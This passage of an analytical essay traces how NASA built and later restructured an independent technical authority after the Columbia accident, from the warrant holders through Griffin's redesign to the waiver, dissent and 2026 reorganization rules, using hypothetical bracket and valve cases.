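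The other comparisons have similar limits. The Board chose these organizations for their good records and did not compare them with organizations that had independent engineers and failed anyway. Submarines also changed in many ways after 1963. The cases can still show that an organization can take control of requirements away from the people who run the schedule and keep doing its work for decades.

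The Navy's experience also suggests that a good structure can decay. In the mid-1980s, after two decades of SUBSAFE, reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat standards as goals. But the Navy set up its independent audit office, whose audits helped expose the problem, only in September 1985. The episode may therefore be stronger evidence for separate auditors than against separate authority.

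Gehman told the September 2003 hearing that NASA and the Air Force, which ran the launch range in Florida, each calculated the risk of every shuttle mission, and that the Air Force's number was much higher. The difference suggests that the answer depended on who did the calculation, though it does not establish which of them was right.

### The recommendations

The Board thought that better procedures would not be enough, and it did not want to ground the shuttle permanently. It decided instead to recommend changing who controlled the shuttle's technology. Recommendation R7.5-1 called for "an independent Technical Engineering Authority" with responsibility for technical requirements and all waivers to them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed eight functions as a minimum:

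- develop and maintain technical standards for every part of the shuttle program
- be the only body that can grant waivers to those standards
- analyze trends and risks in subsystems, in whole systems and across the enterprise
- own the systems for analyzing how parts can fail and for reporting hazards
- analyze hazards across the shuttle as a whole
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- independently verify that a shuttle is ready to launch
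- approve the terms of the recertification that the Board wanted before any shuttle flew beyond 2010

NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly. It would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

Several of these functions cover decisions that the shuttle program had made before Columbia's last flight. The authority, rather than Ron Dittemore's committee, would have decided in October 2002 whether the lost foam was an anomaly. It would also have had to approve the weaker booster rings on the morning of the launch. Its trend analysis might have brought together the foam losses that different offices had handled separately for twenty years. Its engineers might not have reached better conclusions, however, because some people without a launch date to meet also believed that foam was harmless.

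Recommendation R7.5-2 would give Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters "direct line authority" over the entire shuttle safety organization, with independent resources. That office, led by O'Connor, had previously set policy and given advice but had not directed the staff who did the checking. Together, the two recommendations would divide the work much as the Navy did, with one organization responsible for the requirements and another overseeing compliance.

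The authority would be independent of the shuttle program but remain within NASA. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the Board had specified what the organization should do while deliberately "not drawing the wiring diagram", because its members would not be around to make adjustments. Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor on the Board, hoped that working out the details would force NASA to question how it made decisions. Gehman also warned that the authority would need more government employees and that Congress would have to pay for them.

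This freedom allowed disagreement about what would satisfy the Board. NASA was already setting up an engineering center to review technical problems independently, but Gehman testified that the center alone did not fulfill the recommendations. After a hearing that October, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, complained that NASA's first reorganization ideas fell "significantly short of the mark," SpaceNews reported. NASA eventually gave the authority to individual experts.

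### Launch readiness and the power to stop

The Board asked for an authority that would "independently verify launch readiness", but it did not specify what should happen if the authority could not verify that a shuttle was ready, or whether the Administrator could launch it anyway. Although people often describe technical authority as a power to block launches, the recommendation did not give it a veto that nobody in the organization could overrule.

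Control of waivers comes closer to a veto. If a part does not meet a requirement and the only body that can grant a waiver refuses, the program has to fix the part or stay on the ground. Read literally, the word "sole" in the recommendation would prevent even the Administrator from granting a waiver. But the authority would still be part of an agency the Administrator ran, and the Board did not describe any protection for the authority's head like the eight-year term at Naval Reactors.

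The technical authority could refuse a waiver only if there was a requirement to waive. It could have refused one for foam loss, because NASA's rules prohibited debris from the critical part of the tank. It could also write new requirements, but only after recognizing the danger.

The Board's sentence about shutting down flight preparations, which comes from its discussion of the third key, is stronger than anything in R7.5-1 or R7.5-2. The models also leave open whether a technical authority should have the power to stop preparations. In SUBSAFE, the technical authority can hold up a submarine's certification, but the Aerospace Corporation can only advise. Ray Johnson told Congress that the Air Force commander makes the final "go" or "no-go" decision.

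The Board wrote that technical and safety engineers should have a voice "equal to yet independent of" program managers. Two equal parties can deadlock, and then someone above them has to decide. The Board seems to have wanted engineers to have firm control over waivers, and to have left open who would make the final decision on a launch.

### Objections to a separate authority

One objection comes from normal accident theory, which the Board had studied. According to this theory, complex organizations running complex technology will eventually have serious accidents, partly because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees. Each new layer of review adds complexity. The Board accepted some of this and warned NASA not to put "blind faith" in redundant warning systems.

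The Board could reply that R7.5-1 mostly moved an existing power from one office to another. It also made the authority responsible for analyzing hazards across the whole shuttle, where unforeseen interactions arise. This is a fair answer to the objection only if NASA removes the program's own reviews of the same questions instead of adding the authority on top of them.

Separation can also cut reviewers off from information. People who work with hardware every day know things about it that never reach a formal report. The Aerospace Corporation dealt with this by placing its staff alongside the Air Force's program offices, where they talked to their counterparts daily but sent their recommendations up through the company's own management. Johnson attributed launch failures in 1998 and 1999 partly to poor teamwork among the company, the Air Force and the contractors. But an outside review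 also blamed the government for dismantling its oversight too early, so closer teamwork was not the only lesson.

Reviewers who share an office with a program may start to share its assumptions, as the Board's concern about the inspectors at Kennedy illustrates. Having someone outside the program pay and supervise them should make it easier for them to disagree, but they still need enough skill to notice when the program is wrong.

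The most serious objection is that managers may stop feeling responsible for safety. If an outside office owns the requirements, a program manager may treat its approval as proof that the shuttle is safe and pass difficult engineering problems to it. The House Committee on Science asked its witnesses about this in advance. Bowman answered with Rickover's view that responsibility can belong only to an individual, who keeps it even after delegating it. In SUBSAFE, the program manager personally attests that the submarine is fit for sea, even though other people control the requirements. The Air Force commander likewise takes responsibility for the launch after hearing the Aerospace Corporation's advice.

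NASA could copy these arrangements by keeping the program manager's signature on the Certificate of Flight Readiness. The manager would remain formally responsible, but the signature would not guarantee much attention to safety. In October 2002, officials had signed the certificate based on two slides about foam.

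## The technical warrant holders and their replacement

The Board had recommended an independent technical authority, and NASA first gave that authority to named people instead of a new department. According to NASA, the Administrator appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell as the agency's Independent Technical Authority on August 1, 2004. That November, the role went to a new chief engineer, Rex Geveden, a physicist who had been deputy director of Marshall Space Flight Center. In its plan for returning the shuttle to flight, NASA (2005) lists Cantrell as a deputy chief engineer responsible for the authority.

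NASA recruited people from the Navy's SUBSAFE program to help design the system. The system's first principle was that the authority "acts as an individual, not an organization", according to *Risky Business*, a spring 2005 article in *Government Executive*. If a waiver later turned out to be a mistake, NASA would know who had approved it.

### What a warrant allowed

NASA set out the arrangement in a policy directive, NPD 1240.4, and a more detailed procedure, NPR 1240.1. The Administrator gave technical authority to the chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to technical warrant holders. Each warrant had stated limits and belonged to a person rather than to a position, so a holder's successor did not inherit it. Holders could not report to a program manager, and programs could not pay them for warrant work.

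A system warrant covered one vehicle or a major part of it. The shuttle had three, for the orbiter, the propulsion systems and ground operations. The International Space Station had one. A discipline warrant covered a specialty throughout NASA, such as thermal analysis or nondestructive testing. Herb Shivers, for example, held the warrant for system safety engineering and also worked as an assistant to Marshall's director of engineering.

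By May 2005, Geveden had delegated authority to 44 people, Government Executive reported. They apparently included the 29 shuttle experts who, according to the magazine, could act on waivers on Geveden's behalf without his consent for each decision. That April, about 300 waiver requests for the first flight after the accident were still awaiting approval. The magazine compared this with 6,000 waivers for Columbia, but that does not show that the new system had reduced the number, because the 300 were only the pending requests and the 6,000 seems to be a total.

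The 44 warrant holders could not personally check every shuttle system, so each chose "trusted agents", engineers around NASA who collected and analyzed data. Holders and agents charged their hours on warrant work to an Agency Service Pool, a fund set up to keep programs from controlling their pay. The chief engineer drew up the pool's budget and a headquarters council approved it. A shuttle manager could not cut off an inconvenient holder's funds, but the money still had to come from the associate administrators in charge of NASA's missions.

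A warrant holder had the same authority as a program manager only on questions of human safety. The program manager kept control of cost, schedule and the general running of the program. If the two disagreed about safety, either could take the dispute to headquarters. Government Executive reported that no shuttle would fly without Geveden's signature on the Certificate of Flight Readiness, and in its headline called Geveden a "'no' man" with the power to stop a launch. But Geveden's power came from the Administrator, who was also the highest official anyone at NASA could appeal to.

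### One waiver, from request to decision

Suppose a bracket in the orbiter's tail holds a hydraulic line, and the rules require the bracket to withstand 1.4 times the greatest expected load. New vibration measurements suggest that it can withstand only 1.3 times that load. Replacing it would take three weeks, so the shuttle would miss its launch window.

1. The shuttle program asks for a waiver for one flight and sends its reasons to the system warrant holder for the orbiter.
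2. The warrant holder asks a trusted agent at Johnson Space Center to check the measurements and the stress calculation. The agent charges the time to the service pool.
3. The warrant holder consults the discipline warrant holder for structures and reviews the hazard analysis, which shows that a broken line could cost the orbiter its steering during landing.
4. The warrant holder compares three options: replacing the bracket, adding a clamp, or flying with the bracket as it is. The measurements come from only one test, so the holder refuses the waiver but would accept the clamp.
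5. The program manager can add the clamp, replace the bracket, or appeal to headquarters. Because a failure could kill the crew, the manager cannot simply overrule the holder.
6. If the program adds the clamp, Safety and Mission Assurance checks that the work meets the requirement. The holder then gives a position on the orbiter at the Flight Readiness Review.

If the bracket held only a camera for an experiment, its failure might ruin the experiment without endangering anyone. The program manager could then make the decision.

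The refusal in the fourth step depends heavily on the trusted agent's work in the second step, but that agent may also work for the shuttle program at other times and may have helped design the bracket.

### What could go wrong with the authority

NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, to help plan an assessment of the new system. NASA paid for part of the work, partly through the chief engineer's own office. The group started from STAMP, a theory of accidents that Leveson had developed. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) explains that STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when an organization fails to keep the behavior of its people and machines within safe limits, and those limits tend to loosen over the years as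 other goals compete with safety.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, analyzed NASA's management much as engineers analyze a machine. They first defined the hazard as bad engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. They then listed what NASA needed to prevent it, such as qualified people making safety decisions and a way to resolve technical disputes. Next they traced each requirement to the officials responsible for it and looked for requirements assigned to nobody or to several people at once.

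This tracing exposed several gaps. Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, reports that engineers had to raise their technical concerns through the warrant holders but had no defined way to complain about a warrant holder. The plans did not make anyone responsible for training managers and engineers to use hazard analyses in their decisions. NASA was moving some safety engineering from the centers' safety offices to the new authority without settling who would do what, so each side might assume the other was doing the work.

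The group then considered how each official's actions could go wrong. It sorted the dangers into four types:

- The authority approves something unsafe.
- It refuses something safe, and people stop supporting it.
- It takes too long to decide.
- It decides well, but its decisions have too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and flies spacecraft.

The analysis identified about 250 specific risks. For a system warrant holder who handles waivers, these included approving waivers routinely and taking so long that engineers bypassed the holder. NASA had already listed about 100 risks through meetings and interviews with people involved. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the longer list included everything on NASA's. A small part of the difference arose because Leveson's group also covered the Administrator, Congress and the White House. The group could not tell whether NASA had missed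 the other risks or had considered and dropped them.

NASA could not assess all 250 risks at once, so the group separated immediate concerns from those that could wait or that ordinary inspections could handle. Staff support for the system was an immediate concern, while finding successors to the first warrant holders was a longer-term one.

### Two ways the authority could develop

To find out which risks mattered most, the group built a computer simulation from nine connected models, which covered topics such as launch rates, safety budgets, the aging of the shuttles, and the authority's own credibility. In such a simulation, each quantity can affect the others over time. For instance, a credible authority attracts able engineers, whose good work makes it more credible, and a loss of credibility can likewise lead to further loss.

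Dulac and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the settings for the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. The runs followed two patterns.

In more than 75 percent of the simulation runs, the authority quickly became highly effective and kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness then slowly fell because success made people complacent. They began to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. In one typical run, a serious incident or accident still occurred around month 850, when the shuttles were very old.

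In the remaining runs, the authority's effectiveness rose briefly and then collapsed, typically because it had too little staff, money or support. Accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use them. Overwhelmed by problems, they issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

The group used both patterns to look for early signs of trouble.

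| Sign | When it appears | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers accumulate | Once risk is already rising fast | Too late to give much warning |
| More incidents are under investigation | Earlier, as the workload grows | Warrant holders may not hear of every problem |
| Able engineers no longer want to be warrant holders or trusted agents | Potentially before risk rises sharply | Measures the authority's health only indirectly |

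The number of waivers is a weak warning, although it is the figure outsiders most often quote, including in the comparison between 300 and 6,000. A rise in investigations gives earlier notice because warrant holders and their agents can work faster at first. As cases keep arriving, they cut corners, solve problems less thoroughly and fall behind. Dulac and colleagues thought this potential bottleneck was a reason to spread technical decisions among more people.

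The 75 percent figure is the share of successes across a range of settings that the group chose, and a different range could have produced a different share. It is therefore not the probability that the real system would have worked. In an earlier, simpler version of the model, the group represented the authority as better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety officials, which made lower risk almost inevitable. The time scale was also artificial, since month 850 comes after almost 71 years and NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010.

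NASA's plan protected warrant holders from program budgets and schedules, but their trusted agents still had duties on projects. Dulac and colleagues concluded that this reduced the authority's effective independence, a finding that does not depend on the simulation. They also found that the authority's performance depended heavily on safety analyses by NASA and contractor staff outside its control, so even an entirely independent warrant holder could have to base decisions on information prepared by a program's own staff.

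### The system in use

The warrant system was in place for one shuttle flight before NASA began to replace it. Discovery lifted off on July 26, 2005, after an outside task group had accepted NASA's plans for the authority. Several unexpectedly large pieces of foam came off the external tank, although too late in the ascent to pose much danger. NASA (2007) attributed one of the foam losses to a "previously unrecognized failure mechanism", linked to changes in pressure and temperature when crews filled the tank. Independent control of requirements had not enabled NASA to find this mechanism before the flight.

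Discovery's flight also provided some evidence that people had become more willing to speak up, though one flight is too little to judge whether warrants worked. Strips called gap fillers were sticking out between the tiles on the orbiter's belly. At a NASA conference in December 2005, SpaceNews reported, the manager of the orbiter project said that at least 20 people had raised concerns, and that most people would have dismissed the problem before Columbia's last flight. A technical assistant in the space station program complained at the same conference that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level", because ordinary staff might not have had a chance to take part in the changes. Leveson's group had identified a lack of support as an immediate danger, though the assistant was talking about NASA's changes to risk management in general.

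### Griffin's redesign

Michael Griffin became Administrator in April 2005, after NASA had issued most or all of the first warrants. He was an aerospace engineer and had briefly been NASA's chief engineer in the early 1990s, according to Lambright's *Launching a New Mission* (2009). In July, Griffin promoted Geveden to associate administrator, in effect the agency's chief operating officer. Christopher Scolese became chief engineer and took over the Independent Technical Authority. Government Executive's *The New Regime* reported that by October, Griffin had warned that the authority's structure would change.

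Griffin moved technical authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centers. Each center's director would be responsible for it, and below the director it would run through the managers of the engineering department and a chief engineer for each project. NASA planned to abolish both system and discipline warrants, and each center had to write its own plan for the change. In mid-2006 the old and new arrangements were still operating side by side. NASA later wrote the redesign into its general rules for governance and program management.

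One of Griffin's reasons was that everybody should know who commanded whom. Warrant holders had formed a "virtual organization" spread across the centers. An engineer could have a supervisor in a center's engineering department, assignments from a program, and requests from a warrant holder somewhere else. In an April 2006 e-mail to NASA executives, Griffin described two lines of command that met only at the Administrator, one for program managers and another, running through the center directors, for the engineers who set technical requirements for safe operation.

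Griffin also wanted stronger engineering at the centers. In an interview with Government Executive, he criticized the government's habit of hiring contractors to do the core engineering of large systems, and said NASA had begun to do the same. A few dozen warrant holders could refuse poor work, but they could not make up for a center that lacked good engineers. Under the redesign, the engineering department that did the work would also be responsible for its technical quality.

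NASA created technical fellows, senior experts paid about as much as executives, to look after the specialties across the agency. Early plans listed 24 disciplines, from propulsion to human factors. Fellows would maintain standards, advise the chief engineer and work on problems in their field. They would not exercise technical authority, so even NASA's leading propulsion expert could no longer refuse a waiver, only tell the center that it was a mistake.

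### Three certifications before flight

Griffin's e-mail divided responsibility for a flight among three parties, each of which had to certify something different:

- The technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough to support safe operations.
- The program manager certifies that the program has met the requirements for safe flight.
- Safety and Mission Assurance certifies that the program manager has complied with them.

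The division resembles the one in SUBSAFE. It separates whether a spacecraft meets its requirements from whether those requirements would keep it safe. An orbiter could have met the shuttle's heat-protection requirement, which assumed impacts only from tiny particles, and still been in danger from foam. Under Griffin's scheme, the technical authority would have had to vouch for that assumption.

The scheme can still fail if the technical authority's engineers share a mistaken belief with the program, as many engineers did about foam. All three parties could then sign in good faith, even though the program manager and the safety office would be certifying that the spacecraft met a bad requirement.

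Griffin limited the engineers' authority in a second e-mail in May 2006, after some of them had concluded that they owned "all requirements". He wrote that they owned engineering standards, while programs and headquarters decided what a mission had to achieve. Center managers who thought a program was making a bad technical trade-off should argue their case, he wrote, but the program manager or the head of the mission directorate would make the final decision. The Administrator's office could overrule that decision, though Griffin said doing so would be "a big deal".

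### How the redesign compares with the Board's recommendation

The redesign kept the central principle of R7.5-1, that program managers should not be able to rewrite safety requirements on their own. It also kept technical requirements separate from compliance checks. Engineers could still reach the Administrator without going through the program.

NASA gave up on a single authority with the sole power to grant waivers. After the redesign, each center's engineering managers handled engineering requirements, while the centers' safety offices could grant waivers to safety requirements. Two centers might judge similar problems differently, and no discipline warrant holder could make them agree.

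NASA also weakened the authority's financial independence. The service pool had partly met the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's condition that headquarters fund the authority directly. Griffin relied on a separate chain of command to keep the engineers independent. The new arrangement gave authority to people who did engineering work for projects every day.

That closeness had advantages, because engineers in a center's own department would know the hardware well. There were also many more of them than warrant holders, so they were less likely to become a bottleneck like the one in the simulation. The old system had also been less independent than its rules suggested, since its trusted agents already worked on projects. But the redesign extended that conflict of interest from the agents who supplied information to the people who made the decisions.

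Much therefore depends on whether center directors are independent of programs. Griffin made them formally more independent in July 2005, when the directors of NASA's ten centers stopped reporting to the mission directorates, which ran the programs, and began reporting to Geveden. The head of a mission directorate who wanted a launch to go ahead could no longer give orders to the center director whose engineers objected.

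But center directors still needed work for their staff, and programs supplied much of it. This was a pressing problem in 2005. Griffin told Government Executive that NASA had 2,000 civil servants with no assigned job, that it would move work to centers with too little to do, and that it might lay off hundreds of people by the next summer. A director in that position has a reason to keep a large program satisfied, even without pressure from its manager. A center would probably not lose its work for refusing a single waiver, but it might if it got a reputation for being difficult.

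Center directors thus did not answer to programs, but they still depended partly on program money. They had more independence than the shuttle's safety staff had before Columbia, but less than the Board had asked for. A director willing to risk losing work could use the authority well, whereas a warrant holder paid from the pool did not have to take that risk.

Johnson Space Center's engineering line had already failed in a similar position, when it did not press Rodney Rocha's request for pictures of Columbia's wing. Under Griffin's arrangement, Johnson's engineering department would have had formal authority over safety requirements and a much stronger basis for insisting on the pictures. But its managers would still have had to decide to challenge a program their center depended on for work.

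## Checks and balances among program, engineering and safety authorities

By 2007, NASA had written Griffin's two lines of command into its general rules, where they remain. A headquarters council reexamined technical authority in 2018 and left its structure and scope unchanged, according to NASA's decision memo, *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018).

Most of the rules are in two documents. NPD 1000.0C, a governance handbook, sets out who may decide what (NASA, 2020), and NPR 7120.5F covers the management of space flight programs. Both had passed their printed expiry dates by August 2026, but NASA does not appear to have replaced either, so the latest versions, from December 2023 and December 2024, are the best guide to the current rules.

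Recent revisions kept the two lines but changed some of the related work. In 2020, NASA gave urgent disagreements a faster route to the top of the agency. It also added a policy called "Risk Leadership", meant to speed up decisions, partly by cutting requirements to the minimum a project needs, with the technical authorities' agreement. The 2021 revision of NPR 7120.5 moved the management of independent reviews from a separate assessment office to the headquarters organizations that run programs. The chief engineer's office was responsible for the document when NASA issued that revision (NASA, 2021), but in 2023 the responsibility passed to the associate administrator, NASA's highest-ranking civil servant, according to the change history in NASA (2024). These last two changes moved work toward the people who run programs, though neither removed a technical authority's power to refuse a waiver.

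### The two lines

The programmatic line runs from the Administrator's office through the mission directorates (the headquarters organizations for fields such as human space flight and science) to the program managers. Officials in this line decide what a mission must achieve, what it may cost and when it should fly. The institutional line, which includes the technical authorities, runs through the center directors and the offices for engineering, safety, health, procurement and other support. It supplies people and facilities and maintains the rules that apply to every program.

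Neither line is supposed to make the other's decisions. Center directors do not set a program's budget or schedule, and mission directorates do not exercise technical authority. The one exception, which NASA clarified in December 2023, is that a mission directorate can delegate programmatic authority to a center director, who would then be responsible for a program's cost and schedule as well as for the center's engineers.

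Griffin had described the two lines of authority as meeting only at the Administrator. Under the 2020 handbook they met one step lower, because the heads of the mission directorates and the center directors reported to the associate administrator. Administrator Jared Isaacman changed this on May 22, 2026. The mission directorates now report directly to him, NASA (2026) announced, while the center directors still report to Associate Administrator Amit Kshatriya, who also became NASA's chief engineer. On paper, the lines now meet only at the Administrator, as Griffin had described.

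### The three technical authorities

NASA has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. The Administrator delegates each authority to a senior official at headquarters, going through the associate administrator first for engineering and safety. Headquarters then delegates it to named people at the centers, by a route that depends on how many centers are involved. The table is based on NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, from about 2007.

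| Technical authority | Headquarters official | Route to a project at one center | Route to a program involving several centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Chief engineer | Center director, engineering director, project chief engineer | Engineering director, program chief engineer |
| Safety and mission assurance | Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance | Center director, center safety director, project safety lead | Center safety director and a chief safety officer |
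| Health and medical | Chief health and medical officer | Center's chief medical officer | Same |

When several centers share a program, the engineering and safety routes skip the center director, who might otherwise have to judge a dispute between their own center and another.

Programs do not pay the technical authorities who oversee them. A program's chief engineer works for the center's engineering department, whose managers also sign the chief engineer's performance appraisal. Programs do pay many other engineers and safety staff, who may have influence but cannot hold technical authority, regardless of their expertise. NASA's training presentation *Technical Authority* (2007) distinguishes such influence from "Technical Authority (Capital T and Capital A)". These staff still do most of the detailed analysis, as they did under the warrant system.

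NASA also dropped the warrants' premise that authority should belong to an individual. A program chief engineer has to give the program the view of the center's engineers, or of NASA's engineers generally, rather than a personal opinion. The engineers must settle their differences before they answer. This protects a program from contradictory instructions, but an outvoted specialist may have to file a dissent for the program to hear the minority view.

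In 2007 NASA also let a program's chief engineer serve as its systems engineering manager, with the program manager's agreement. Someone in both roles could end up reviewing requirements they had helped write. NASA therefore required the agency's chief engineer to approve each case and an engineer without the double role to agree to any change in those requirements.

### Which refusals bind a program

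A technical authority's refusal to relax a requirement is binding only if a technical authority set that requirement. NASA illustrated this with a pressure tank; the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose an agency standard requires the tank to withstand 1.5 times the pressure it will hold, and a program chooses 2.0 for its own design. The program can later lower that to 1.5 without the engineers' permission. To go to 1.4, it needs a waiver from the organization that set the standard or from that organization's delegate.

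If the engineers refuse the waiver, the program manager can accept their answer, withdraw the request or appeal. The refusal stands until a higher official reverses it.

The technical authority is one member of the board that considers the program's own requirements, and the board's chair decides. The technical authority mostly advises as an experienced colleague, and the program may accept or reject that advice. If the technical authority considers the chair's decision a serious mistake, it can formally dissent, but dissent does not automatically stop the program from going ahead.

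### Four decisions about one risk

Before NASA knowingly flies with a safety risk, several people must sign off on different things. The handbook covers the first three acts in the table below, and the fourth is the compliance check that Griffin assigned to Safety and Mission Assurance in 2006.

| Act | Who performs it | Question | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurring | The technical authorities concerned | Is the risk acceptable on its technical merits? | Blocks the decision until the objectors change their minds or a higher official overrules them |
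| Consenting | The people in danger, or their spokesperson, with their supervisors | Are we willing to bear it? | Leaves a required agreement missing, with no time limit |
| Accepting | The program, project or operations manager | Will I go ahead with it? | Stops the program unless a superior takes over the decision |
| Certifying compliance | Safety and Mission Assurance | Does the spacecraft meet its requirements? | Lasts until the program fixes the problem or gets a waiver |

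These acts are easy to confuse because all of them can look like approval. An astronaut who consents to a risk is not vouching for the hardware and usually has to rely on the engineers' findings. The program manager remains responsible for the flight even when an engineer concurs. Compliance means only that the requirements were met, and they may not be good enough.

The handbook requires the crew to "formally agree to assume the risk" but does not specify what happens if they refuse, including when their supervisors agree. A program could hardly fly an unwilling crew, but it might look for a different one.

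The head of Safety and Mission Assurance had a more direct power under the 2007 organization rules. This official or a delegate could suspend any operation or project activity in an extreme case that presented an unacceptable risk to people, property or the mission. NASA told staff in a training presentation that the new technical authority process did not weaken this power. The rule quoted in the presentation set no time limit on a suspension, but the safety chief works for the Administrator, who could presumably lift one.

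### Formal dissent

A formal dissent is a disagreement that someone thinks important enough for higher management to review. Any NASA employee or team member can file one, whatever their rank. People who would have chosen differently but can live with the decision are expected to support it. NASA called the procedure "Dissenting Opinion" until August 2020. It has five main steps:

1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record and through the formal process. Complaining in a meeting is not enough.
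2. The two sides work out which facts they agree on, and each sets out its position, reasons and recommendation.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management in each line involved. A dispute between a program manager and the program's chief engineer therefore goes to officials above both of them.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome, or with how managers handled the case, can appeal again, if necessary as far as the Administrator.
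5. Anyone who overrules a lower authority or rejects a dissent has to explain the decision to the person who raised the issue, and to the officials above that person.

A center director who thinks the matter is urgent can ask for a quick hearing at any level, including the Administrator's.

NASA told its staff that disputes should be resolved before a program acts "whenever possible", but that a program manager could proceed "at risk" while a dissent was under way. The manager first had to tell the next level of both lines of authority. This is reasonable for work that technicians can undo, because the program loses only time and money if the dissenter wins. But an appeal that succeeds after liftoff may be too late to help the crew.

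The procedure also requires a "clear and sound rationale", which could bring back the reversed burden of proof that engineers faced in January 2003. But a dissenter can object to a decision not to collect evidence. Rodney Rocha could have argued that the damage calculation was too uncertain to rely on, without proving that Columbia's wing had a hole in it. He would still have had to file the dissent, and in 2003 he did not send the e-mail of protest he had written. The current rules make going over a manager's head a normal procedure, which may make it less frightening, though a dissenter still has to work with that manager afterward.

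### A valve with too many cycles

Suppose NASA is preparing its own crew capsule for launch. One valve feeds helium to the propellant tanks of the thrusters that bring the capsule home. An agency engineering standard requires NASA to test a valve design through at least as many cycles (openings and closings) as the flight valve will have gone through by the end of the mission. Engineers have tested this design through 10 cycles. Ground checks have already put the flight valve through 9, and the mission needs 5 more, for a total of 14. Launch is 20 days away, but replacing the valve would take 30 days because technicians would have to take part of the capsule apart.

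On day 1 the program manager requests a waiver for this valve on this flight. The evidence is that two prototypes went through 20 cycles without leaking. The program's chief engineer sends the request to the center's engineering director, who has authority from headquarters to grant waivers of the standard, and makes sure the next level up knows about it.

The engineering director consults the center's valve specialists and refuses on day 3. Two successes are weak evidence, because even if half of all such valves leaked by the twentieth cycle, two in a row would still pass a quarter of the time. The prototypes also had a different seal. Accepting the refusal or withdrawing the request would leave the standard in force and delay the launch by at least 10 days.

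The program manager files a formal dissent on day 4. Both sides agree on the number of cycles and the prototype results, but disagree about whether those results apply to the flight valve. They take the case to the head of the human space flight directorate and to NASA's chief engineer. After telling both officials, the program manager has technicians continue closing up the capsule, although they will have to reopen it if the appeal fails. The manager can take that risk, but cannot launch without the waiver.

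The two officials want more evidence before choosing between the arguments. On day 6 they order a test of eight valves of the flight design for 28 cycles each, twice the number the mission requires. By day 13 none has leaked. The chance of this result would be 1 in 256 if half of such valves leaked within 28 cycles, but 43 percent if one in ten did. The specialists therefore also take the valves apart, and find the seals barely worn. The chief engineer grants a waiver for one valve, one flight and no more than 14 cycles.

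The signatures follow on day 14:

- The engineering and safety authorities concur that the remaining risk is acceptable. The health and medical authority concurs too, after checking that the crew could cope with a longer stay in orbit if the valve stuck.
- The crew's spokesperson and supervisors agree to bear the risk.
- The program manager accepts the risk.
- Safety and Mission Assurance certifies that the capsule meets its requirements, with the waiver listed.
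- The head of the mission directorate approves launch readiness.

If the chief engineer had upheld the refusal, the program manager could have appealed to the Administrator, who could have granted the waiver anyway.

The outcome might have been different if the program had chosen the 10-cycle limit and no agency standard applied. The program manager could then have raised the limit to 14 on day 1. The engineering director would have been the one to file a dissent, and the program could have kept working toward launch during the review. The engineers could still have withheld their concurrence in the safety risk, but they would have had no binding requirement to cite.

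### The Administrator as final judge

The main objection to the arrangement is that every appeal ends with the Administrator, who also has to deliver missions on time. This objection gained force in 2026. The mission directorates now report directly to the Administrator, and in a note to all staff that September, published in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman wrote that he, "Amit" and two others were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to get valves and other parts back on schedule. An agency head can properly chase late parts, but "Amit" is evidently Kshatriya, and a chief engineer who has pressed a supplier to deliver a valve quickly may later have to decide whether that valve is fit to fly.

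Kshatriya's two jobs also overlap in NASA's written rules. In the December 2024 version of NPR 7120.5, the associate administrator approves the agreement that commits NASA to a program. Unless NASA has since reassigned that approval, the same person now approves a program's main commitments and heads the engineers who may object to how the program meets them. The double appointment also removes someone who might have settled such a dispute, because the chief engineer's superior in the engineering line used to be someone else.

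NASA instead presented the change as a way to protect "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". A mission directorate would find it harder to ignore a chief engineer who is also the agency's top civil servant. Scott Pace, who worked at NASA headquarters under Griffin, thought the reorganization as a whole "looks reasonable", according to the SpacePolicyOnline article *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). The rules may change again. New Space Economy's *NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman Workforce Message Signals a Mission-Centered Agency Realignment* (2026) reported that Isaacman also asked for recommendations on strengthening the technical authorities, with advice from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

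In *The Role of Governance*, Griffin argued that programs want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want everything to be perfect whatever it costs. If one side always won, either the project or the institution would suffer, so someone responsible for both has to decide between them. He gave the example of the shuttle flight STS-121, when a dispute over foam reached him because lower-level officials could not agree. He wrote that decisions "of that magnitude" deserve the attention of top management.

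Accountability is a good reason to give the Administrator the final decision, because the Administrator answers to the President and Congress for a lost crew as well as for a late mission. An engineer with an absolute veto could keep a spacecraft on the ground without answering for the delay. The argument is less convincing about impartiality, since moving a decision to the top of NASA does not remove the conflict of interest that shuttle managers had in October 2002.

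The appeal procedure makes it harder for a serious objection to disappear on the way up. Both sides must set out their facts and reasons before an appeal reaches the Administrator, and an Administrator who overrules the engineers must explain why. That explanation is also supposed to go to the officials above the dissenter, but none of them outranks the Administrator.

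## The STS-121 launch decision and the difference between a no-go and a veto

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and Bryan O'Connor, still the head of Safety and Mission Assurance, both declared in writing that they were "no-go" for launching the shuttle Discovery on STS-121. Administrator Michael Griffin approved the launch anyway. Scolese held the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA was then moving from the warrant holders to the centers. If the two men's positions included the power to stop a launch, this was an obvious occasion to use it.

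### The ice-frost ramps

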